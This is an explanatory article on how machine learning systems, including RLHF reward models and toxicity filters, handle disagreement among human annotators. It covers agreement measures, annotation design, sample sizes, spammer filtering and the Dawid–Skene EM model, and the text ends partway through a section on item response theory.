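# Learning decisions and rewards from human annotators who disagree

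## What annotator disagreement is and where learning systems meet it

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same item and give different answers. An annotator is anyone who gives a label, rating or preference for an item, such as a crd worker, a radiologist or a contractor comparing two chatbot replies. Most machine learning systems learn from examples that people have judged. Most training methods expect one correct answer per example, so when annotators disagree, someone has to decide what the system should learn.

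Suppose a news site wants to train a filter for toxic comments. One comment under a football report reads "You people never learn." Of ten annotators, seven call it toxic and three do not.

The three annotators may have made a mistake, such as skimming, hitting the wrong button, or forgetting that the site's instructions count contempt for a group as toxic. If so, the correct label is "toxic", and the site can outvote or discard their labels.

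The comment may instead be ambiguous. "You people" could mean the club's directors or an ethnic group, and the sentence alone does not show which. In that case, every annotator did the job properly, and a hundred more would probably split in much the same way. The rest of the thread would help, but without it "70% toxic" is a fair description, and a filter that learned to label the comment simply "toxic" would be more certain than the annotators are as a group.

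The ten annotators could also come from two groups that disagree about how much contempt is acceptable in public, and the site happened to hire seven from one and three from the other. If the numbers had been reversed, the comment would have been labeled "not toxic". More context will not resolve this disagreement. The site has to choose whose judgment the filter should follow, which requires knowing who gave which label.

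### How often each reading is right

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in slightly different ways. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists faulty annotation design (including poor work by annotators), ambiguous text and differing perspectives. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on language data, sort causes into data, task and annotator factors, and mark each as systematic or random, since a model can learn only from the systematic part. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, match each cause with a remedy. For ambiguity, they recommend rewriting the instructions if those leave the answer open, and reprocessing or dropping the item if it lacks the necessary information. The wrong remedy can do harm. They cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to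 pay many annotators, which does not fix a task that was unclear from the start.

Error accounts for the smaller part of disagreement in at least one important kind of data, comparisons of chatbot responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people compared the same pair of responses. After the researchers set aside pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then classified the causes of disagreement in 50 contested pairs from each dataset, often finding several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14%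 and 24%. These shares are rough because the samples were small and the researchers' chance-corrected agreement on the causes was only about 0.6.

Differences between groups of annotators can be real and can reflect expertise. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a study in which people read hedged phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the writer thought the condition was. Annotators with medical training inferred a higher likelihood than lay annotators did. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so the medical reading is probably the better one, even where lay annotators outnumber the doctors. But group membership only weakly predicts one person's answers. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging word similarity or sentiment.

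### The label table

The raw material for everything that follows is a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Here is a small invented one, with T for "toxic" and N for "not toxic":

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Share "toxic" | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | – | 1.00 | toxic |
| 2 | N | N | N | – | N | 0.00 | not toxic |
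| 3 | T | T | N | N | T | 0.60 | toxic |
| 4 | N | – | N | N | T | 0.25 | not toxic |
| 5 | T | T | – | N | N | 0.50 | tie |

The dashes mark comments that an annotator never saw. Real tables are sparse, meaning mostly blank, because one person rarely has time to label more than a small part of a large dataset.

The five middle columns contain the disaggregated labels, which are individual labels kept with the identity of the person who gave each one. A consensus label is the single label that a team computes from them. Majority vote is the simplest way to get one, but it fails on comment 5, where the vote is tied. Statistical models that weight annotators by their estimated reliability, starting with Dawid and Skene's in 1979, can break such ties. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer, used as the training target in place of a single answer. The soft label of comment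 3 is 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic.

A reference label is the label that counts as correct when somebody scores a model or a team. It is often the consensus label, but not always. Suppose the site's head moderator reads comment 3 in its thread and rules it not toxic, and the site scores its filter against the moderator's rulings. A filter that answers "toxic" then matches the consensus label but is marked wrong.

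### Where learning systems use the table

One use of the table is to train a classifier, such as the comment filter, which assigns each new item to a category. Another is to train a reward model, which scores responses and whose scores guide the training of a second model. The table can also help decide when a person should take over from the model and which person it should be.

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a numerical reward, such as points in a game, which the system learns to maximize. Nobody can write down such a reward for "a helpful answer". *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the environment's reward with a person who compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*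 (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the idea to language models in three steps. Annotators first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. (The difference between the two scores represents the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model.) Finally, the language model produced responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. RLHF is now one part of a longer training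 process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

People often call such systems "human in the loop", a phrase that covers two arrangements. In the first, people give labels or comparisons at training time and are absent when the finished model answers, as in RLHF. Their disagreement gives the model conflicting targets. In the second, a person is present at decision time. When the model receives a new comment, it either decides alone, hands the comment to a moderator, or combines its own prediction with the moderator's answer. Disagreement then makes the outcome depend on who happens to get the case, since Ana would remove comment 3 and Dev would leave it up.

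### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead badly when one label is rare. Artstein gives the example of marking gene-renaming phrases in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, where only about 200 belong to such phrases. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text.

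Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by asking how far agreement exceeds what arbitrary labelling would produce. If A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The best known are kappa (a name that several slightly different coefficients share) and Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is usually written in terms of disagreement, as 1 − D_o/D_e. It copes with blank cells, and it can count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

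Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. Together they used fourteen 0s and six 1s. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the chance of getting a 0 and a 1 when drawing two of these twenty labels at random, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, because 60 per cent agreement is only slightly better than the 56 per cent expected by chance.

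Correcting for chance also lowers the agreement figures from RLHF. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which the paper calls "quite high". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, the figure was 72%, where random answers would give 50%. If annotators chose the two positions equally often, 72% corresponds to a coefficient of (0.72 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.44. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Computational linguists usually require 0.8 before they call an annotation reliable.

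We can infer very little about the cause of disagreement from a low alpha. In the invented table, pairs of annotators agree in 21 of 34 comparisons, and alpha is 0.30. Ana and Ben never contradict each other, nor do Carla and Dev, while Eve sides with the first pair on comment 3, with Dev on comment 5 and with nobody on comment 4. That could be two camps and one careless annotator. It could also be luck, since there are only five comments, though luck could not explain the same pattern across five thousand. If we shuffle the labels in each row among the annotators who labelled that comment, the camps disappear but alpha is still exactly 0.30, because the formula uses only the number of T's and N's in each row and in the whole table. Xu and Jurgens make the general complaint that kappa and alpha conflate ambiguity with unreliability.

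A high agreement value can also be misleading. Artstein describes four annotators who rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on the replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 on the evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The overall figure was high because the annotators could tell evasions from answers, but they could not reliably rank one evasion above another. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators who all misread the concept in the same way will also agree very well.

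More informative checks need each annotator's individual labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in one dataset into item difficulty, individual annotators' habits and the tendency of particular pairs to agree or disagree. Much of the disagreement came from stable habits and from pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed, and item difficulty was not the main source. Random mistakes would not produce such consistent patterns.

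### From noise to information

For decades researchers treated disagreement as noise around a true answer. They rewrote guidelines until agreement rose, settled the remaining disagreements by vote, or threw out the contested items. Part of the disagreement in the summarization project did behave like noise, since taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

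Some annotator disagreement would not go away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how views of disagreement changed, citing Aroyo and Welty, who argued that it often reflects real ambiguity in the items, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that the splits persisted as they collected more ratings. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2021), Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues surveyed the evidence across language and image tasks and compared training methods on the available datasets. Where each item had many judgments from careful annotators, training on soft labels beat training on a single label, even a high-quality one. Where judgments were fewer or lower in quality, training on both kinds of label usually did best when the researchers scored models against a single correct answer.

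Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current term, "human label variation", for the disagreement that remains when annotators are doing their best. It arises because the item is ambiguous, the annotators are unsure, their views differ, or several answers are right. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be right, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Xu and Jurgens find that models have made a similar shift, from estimating one hidden true answer to predicting the answers of individual annotators, then of groups, and most recently the full distribution of answers.

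Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue for preserving variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the plurality of human values. They object that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per comparison or collapse several annotators' judgments into one label. Their argument for preserving variation is about what developers ought to value, so evidence that disagreement is systematic is not enough to establish it. For example, a site can accept that its annotators hold two coherent views of "You people never learn" and still decide to enforce one of them.

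All of this assumes that someone can tell variation from error, which is hard in practice. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites interviews in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from labels that broke the instructions. It also warns against treating distance from the average as a sign of bias, since the outlier may be the one annotator who knows the community under discussion. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), the VariErr dataset's makers separated error from variation in 500 items by adding a second round to validate the labels.

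## Collecting labels so that disagreement can be interpreted

How a team collects labels largely determines whether it can tell variation from error. If the news site's annotators disagree about "You people never learn", the team needs to know what question they thought they were answering, how closely they resemble the site's readers, and whether they would give the same answers next week.

### One rule or each person's own view

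The site could write a rule, such as "contempt for any group, named or not, counts as toxic", and ask annotators whether the comment breaks it. Or it could ask annotators whether they personally find the comment toxic. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation.

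If two annotators apply the same rule and disagree, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule does not settle the case, so the site should retrain people or rewrite the rule. If the site asked for personal views, both annotators can be right, and low agreement is not a sign of careless work. The drawback is that mistakes become harder to find, because an annotator who hit the wrong button looks the same as one who is not easily offended.

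Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect labels. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech.

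| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. So the detailed guidelines raised agreement, while merely telling people to apply criteria did little. A dataset with thin instructions may well be a survey of opinions, even if its makers thought they were applying a standard.

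A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be bad. Whoever chooses it may not consult the people it affects. Rules also can't cover every case, though some companies write long guidelines to try. The Facebook moderation guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

The question to ask annotators depends on what the labels are for. A site that enforces one policy needs labels that follow that policy, which are hard to get from a survey of opinions. If a site wants to know which comments divide its readers, it will learn little from annotators who all apply one rule. Some sites need both kinds of label. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but also record dissenting opinions.

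The answer format also affects how disagreement can be interpreted. If annotators must pick exactly one label, a split may mean that each was torn between labels, or that each was sure and they disagreed. *Beyond yes or no* formats can distinguish these cases.

 

One such format lets annotators tick several labels. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) used it for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators still ticked only one label in 83% of responses. Most of the variation therefore came from people who made clear but different judgments. For preference data, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting ratings as well as comparisons, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how much better the chosen one seemed and tends to favour assertive answers.

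### Whom to ask and how many

Labels that record personal views are only as representative as the people who gave them. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to recruit annotators for preference datasets the way pollsters recruit respondents, by defining the target population, setting quotas for its main groups, and using several recruitment channels to reach people whom a single platform would miss. An analysis they cite found that developers of major models had almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. They accept that their proposals cost more.

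Background information also lets a team correct for an unbalanced sample after the labels are collected. Suppose the seven people who called "You people never learn" toxic all belong to one group, and the three who didn't all belong to another. If the site's readers are split evenly between the two groups, the site can give each group half the weight, which lowers the estimated share of readers who find the comment toxic from 0.7 to 0.5. This correction is called poststratification. Half of the estimate now depends on only three people, so hiring more annotators from their group would still be better.

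Even a perfectly random sample can mislead if it is small. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment toxic and 40% would not, and the site asks five readers at random. The majority gives the minority's answer whenever three or more of the five come from the 40%, which has a probability of

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

Nearly a third of such votes would go the wrong way. With fifty readers, about 6% would, and another 4% would tie.

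A soft label is also imprecise when it comes from only a few annotators. The standard error of a share p estimated from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a share of 0.6 is about 0.22 with five people and 0.07 with fifty. An observed share of 0.6 from five annotators is therefore compatible with almost anything from a clear majority against to near unanimity in favour.

Close splits are common in some data. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), many people judged whether each of 990 chatbot conversations was safe. For about a quarter of them, "safe" and "unsafe" each got between 15 and 25 votes. With only three to five annotators per conversation, researchers could easily have missed this disagreement.

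### Many items or many labels

Fifty labels for every comment would be expensive, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. The better choice depends on what the team wants to estimate.

Suppose the site can afford 1,000 labels and wants the average share of "toxic" answers across all its comments. With N comments and K labels for each, the squared standard error of that average is

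σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK),

where σ_b² is the variance of the true share from comment to comment and σ_w² is the average variance of a single label around its comment's share. The budget fixes NK, so the second term stays the same however the site divides its money, and more comments always shrink the first. If the shares average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then σ_b² is 0.09 and σ_w² is 0.15. Labelling 200 comments five times each gives a standard error of about 0.024, and labelling 20 comments fifty times each gives 0.068. (This assumes a fresh random annotator for every label. If the same five people label everything, their shared leanings never average out.)

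*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared ways of ranking systems by human ratings. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test larger numbers such as ten or fifty.

Collecting more labels per item helps when the team wants to measure the disagreement itself. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests of two models, using distributions fitted to five real sets of labels. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human labels, and model B's came from a distribution mixed with noise. A was therefore better by construction, and the researchers looked for the smallest total number of labels that would reliably show it. For every dataset, 1,000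 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that extra items help more when the score measures agreement with the majority vote, while extra annotators help more when it compares the full range of answers.

Some projects may need more than a thousand labels. The simulation draws each label independently from the item's distribution, so it doesn't account for some annotators being stricter or more lenient than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a case in which a different way of resampling the data raised the number of labels required from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and several other metrics.

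### Asking the same person twice

Adding more annotators doesn't show whether each of them would give the same answer again. Suppose ten people label a comment and six call it toxic. A week later the same ten label it again, and again six call it toxic. If they are the same six, the group contains two stable opinions. But if all ten are undecided and each says "toxic" 60% of the time, the overall split would also look much the same in both weeks. On average, only 52% of people would then repeat their answer (0.6² + 0.4²).

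*From Ground Truth to Measurement* sets this out as a statistical model. The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt).

Here μ_j is the annotators' shared reading of item j, and δ_ij is the stable difference between that reading and annotator i's own. β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i covers the annotator's general habits, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is whatever went differently on that occasion, such as tiredness or a slip. With one label per person per item, we can't separate δ_ij from σ_ijt. Eve may read comment 4 differently from everyone else, or she may have been distracted. If she labels it again, δ_ij stays the same and σ_ijt changes.

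The researchers applied the model to VariErr, the dataset with a validation round. Its four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then judged all the labels and explanations two months later. The disagreement seemed to come more from the items or more from the people depending on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier label, items hardly varied (0.05), but annotators varied a lot (1.19). In the fitted model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and one who was a standard deviation less consistent rejected about 21%. With only four annotators, these estimates of how much people differ are rough.

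Preferences between chatbot responses seem to be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

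These numbers are barely enough to show that strong preferences last better than weak ones, though that is plausible. The 95% margin of error is about 18 points for the weak preferences and 13 for the strong ones, even before accounting for the pairs coming from just ten people. Not every change was a reversal, since a participant who moved to "about the same" also counted as not keeping the same side.

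The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences, where it predicted the participant's choice 72.8% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier choices at a similar rate, 73.9%, but a model could exceed that rate. If people hold a fixed preference and answer against it 10% of the time, two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicted the preference would match 90% of single answers. Excluding the weak preferences also creates a problem, because a model trained and tested on clear cases may never learn which responses people consider nearly equal.

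Few datasets include repeat labels from the same people on the same items, so *From Ground Truth to Measurement* tests its model only on VariErr. A team collecting repeat labels has to choose how long to wait between the two rounds. People may remember their answers if the wait is too short, and they may have changed their minds if it is too long.

### Answers with no preference behind them

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded preferences do not reflect any stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Respondents will answer a question they have never thought about, and may make up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

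In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, one annotator saw the prompt "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts contained the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

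All 44 cases were inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 is a share of the inconsistencies, not of all preferences, and does not show that most preference data is empty. The researchers also relied partly on content to decide what was a non-attitude, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about generic content was put in that category. An unstable choice can still be informative. Someone who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for it, which a probabilistic reward model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that it does not apply to answers that reflect no preference or that depend on the wording.

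They also found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, because inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. One possible reason is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case the filter would favour annotators who rate severely over those who distinguish carefully between prompts. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

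Retests also miss annotators who consistently interpret the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every retest. Interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions is a better way to find these differences.

### Choosing whom to ask next

Active learning spends a labelling budget in stages. A team trains a model on the labels it has, uses the model to pick the most informative unlabelled items (often those the model is least certain about), collects labels for them and repeats. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the standard method assumes each item has one true label, annotators always supply it, and every label costs the same. When people legitimately disagree, the method can waste money.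 A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split between annotators is uncertain about that item, so the method may select it for more labels even though they will not remove the split.

One remedy is to choose the annotator as well as the item. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways to do this. One picks the available annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the annotator whose past items least resemble the new one, and a third picks the annotator who differs most from the others available. The experiments used existing datasets, revealing stored labels one at a time to simulate collecting them.

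On 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety labels each, these methods needed roughly 30 to 38% fewer labels than training on everything. But choosing annotators at random saved 37%, so most of the saving came from collecting labels one at a time. The choice of annotator affected whose views the model fitted. Picking the most different annotator improved the fit to the tenth of annotators whose views the model fitted worst (a divergence of 0.37 instead of 0.45, where lower is better), but worsened the fit to the overall distribution (0.14 instead of 0.10). On datasets with three or four labels per item, there were few annotators to choose from, and the benefits were less consistent.

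Seeking out minority views also distorts the shares. If the site keeps asking the people most inclined to give the rarer answer, a 60–40 split will drift towards 50–50 in the table. The site may want this for training, but it can't treat the table as a survey of its readers unless it recorded how it chose each annotator and can correct for the selection.

### Spam filters and sincere dissent

Some crowd workers click through a task without reading it. A common defence is to score each annotator by how well their labels fit everyone else's, using either simple agreement or a statistical model of reliability, and remove the lowest scorers.

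Filtering out annotators who often disagree with others can remove the wrong people. Suppose each comment splits readers 80–20 in favour of "not toxic". A spammer who always clicks "not toxic" will agree with a random reader 80% of the time. A sincere annotator who says "toxic" one time in five, like the average reader, will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a more easily offended annotator will agree even less often. The filter would therefore remove the most easily offended annotators first and keep the spammer.

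Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters on two datasets that still contained known spammers, a chatbot safety dataset (19 of 123 annotators) and a survey of crowd workers (40 of 207). On the survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety data, two of the three beat that baseline, but only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the annotators. Once filters removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' labels looked much like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to detect random answers.

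The researchers advise removing very few people on the basis of their labels alone. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as time spent or attention checks, is safer, though honest people sometimes fail attention checks. Test questions with supposedly obvious answers need particular care. The plan for the sentence dataset in which people could tick several labels was to use 12 unanimous items from an earlier dataset for quality control, but even items that had once been unanimous showed systematic variation.

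### What to keep

A team that stores only the majority vote cannot do any of these checks later. The following records are easy to keep during labeling, and most cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator, and background details they agreed to share | Link one person's labels, compare groups and reweight an unbalanced sample |
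| Every original answer, including ties, "unsure" and repeats | Tell weak preferences from strong ones and measure consistency |
| The order of items and the position of each response | Check whether order or position changed the answers |
| The time of each label, time spent and session | Spot rushed work and drift within a session |
| The exact instructions and examples, with version dates | Establish which question each label answers |
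| How the team chose annotators and items | Correct for deliberate oversampling |
| Excluded labels, with the reason for exclusion | Test whether a filter removed sincere minority answers |

Excluded labels are especially easy to lose. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam, but only two were still available with both several labels per item and the responses of known spammers. Individual labels are often lost too, but a team that kept them can publish them later. HelpSteer2, for example, was first released with only average scores, and an update added the individual annotations.

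## Inferring one answer from conflicting labels

A site that enforces one written policy needs one label per comment, even when its annotators disagree. It can count votes or use statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is, even without known correct answers.

### When majority vote works

With two possible answers, majority vote works well if the annotators are right more often than wrong, make their mistakes independently and are about equally accurate. If three such annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that further.

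Unequal skill also causes problems for majority voting. If the three annotators' accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the site would do better to use only the strong annotator's labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe the same problem in radiology, where several novices who make the same mistake outvote the one expert. Giving the expert more weight would solve this, but the usual way to find the expert is to compare everyone's labels with the correct answers, which the site doesn't have.

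### Weighting annotators by their errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way around this for errors in patient records. Their model assumes that each item has one unobserved true label. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label. For the comment filter, one row of Dev's matrix gives how often Dev answers "toxic" and "not toxic" when the comment is toxic, and the other gives how often he does so when it is not.

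The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know the true label, knowing one annotator's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Ana and Ben will still agree often, because both tend to call toxic comments toxic. But among toxic comments, Ben should be no more likely to miss the ones Ana missed than the ones she caught.

Write p_c for the share of items whose true label is c, and π_i(c, k) for the probability that annotator i answers k when the truth is c. If y_ij is the label that annotator i gave item j, the likelihood of the whole table is

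L = ∏_j Σ_c p_c ∏_i π_i(c, y_ij),

where the last product covers only the annotators who labelled item j. Blank cells therefore cause no difficulty.

If we knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each label is the true one. Suppose the earlier annotators, with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, answer 1, 0 and 0, and both labels are equally likely beforehand. If the truth is 1, the chance of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is 0, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of 1 is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the annotators answered 0.

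In log-odds this is a weighted vote. An annotator who is right with probability a, whatever the true label, gets weight ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.2 for the strong annotator and 0.4 for each of the others. An annotator whose answers don't depend on the true label gets no weight. So a spammer who always clicks "not toxic" does little harm here, although a filter based on agreement would keep them. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, found such a person among the confessed spammers in an online language game. This player gave the most common answer at least 92% of the time for every true label, so the rows of the fitted confusion matrix were nearly identical and the player's votes had almost no effect on the inferred labels.

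The weights are correct only if the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose the two dissenters have accuracy 0.8 instead of 0.6. If they judged separately, the probability of 1 falls to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36, so their answer is more likely. If one copied the other, there is only one dissenting judgment and the probability of 1 is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, so counting the copy as a second judgment would reverse the decision.

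### Estimating the weights without the answers

Dawid and Skene's method finds the confusion matrices and the true labels together with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current matrices and computes the probability q_j(c) that the true label of item j is c:

q_j(c) = p_c ∏_i π_i(c, y_ij) / Σ_c′ p_c′ ∏_i π_i(c′, y_ij).

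The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates everything else from them:

p_c = (1/N) Σ_j q_j(c),

π_i(c, k) = (sum of q_j(c) over items that annotator i labelled k) / (sum of q_j(c) over all items that annotator i labelled).

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the increase is very small. Most implementations start from the vote shares.

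We can run this by hand on the invented table of five comments. The shares of "toxic" votes were 1, 0, 0.6, 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to an expected 2.35 toxic comments. Ana labelled all five and called comments 1, 3 and 5 toxic. These account for 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 of the 2.35, so the first estimate of her hit rate is 2.1/2.35 = 0.89. The middle columns below show the results of the same calculation for everyone, and the last two show the algorithm's final values.

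| Annotator | Toxic comments caught, round 1 | Non-toxic comments passed, round 1 | Toxic caught, final | Non-toxic passed, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carla | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Dev | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Eve | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probability that comment 5, which was tied, is toxic rises from 0.65 after one round to 0.99 after five. For comment 3, it rises from 0.65 to 0.97. Ana and Ben are estimated to be infallible, and Eve's labels have no effect.

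Five comments are too few to justify that much confidence. If EM starts from Carla's and Dev's answers instead of the vote shares, it stays there. In that solution, only comment 1 is toxic, Carla and Dev never make a mistake, and Ana and Ben flag too much. The likelihood of the Ana-and-Ben solution is only 1.7 times higher. EM can stop at the likelihood peak nearest its starting point, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general. Running it from several starting points at least shows whether there are rival answers.

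Real datasets are larger, and the method is often more accurate than majority vote on them. Paun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.94 for Dawid and Skene's model and 0.88 for majority vote on the language game, where a few good players worked alongside many poor ones. Both reached 0.99 on a dataset of word meanings whose 34 annotators were nearly all excellent. Researchers have since applied the same algorithm to preferences between chatbot responses.

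### Some items are harder than others

A confusion matrix gives an annotator the same error rates on every item with the same true label. This is unrealistic, since almost anyone can spot an explicit slur but far fewer people will recognise a coded one.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

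σ(a_i − b_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

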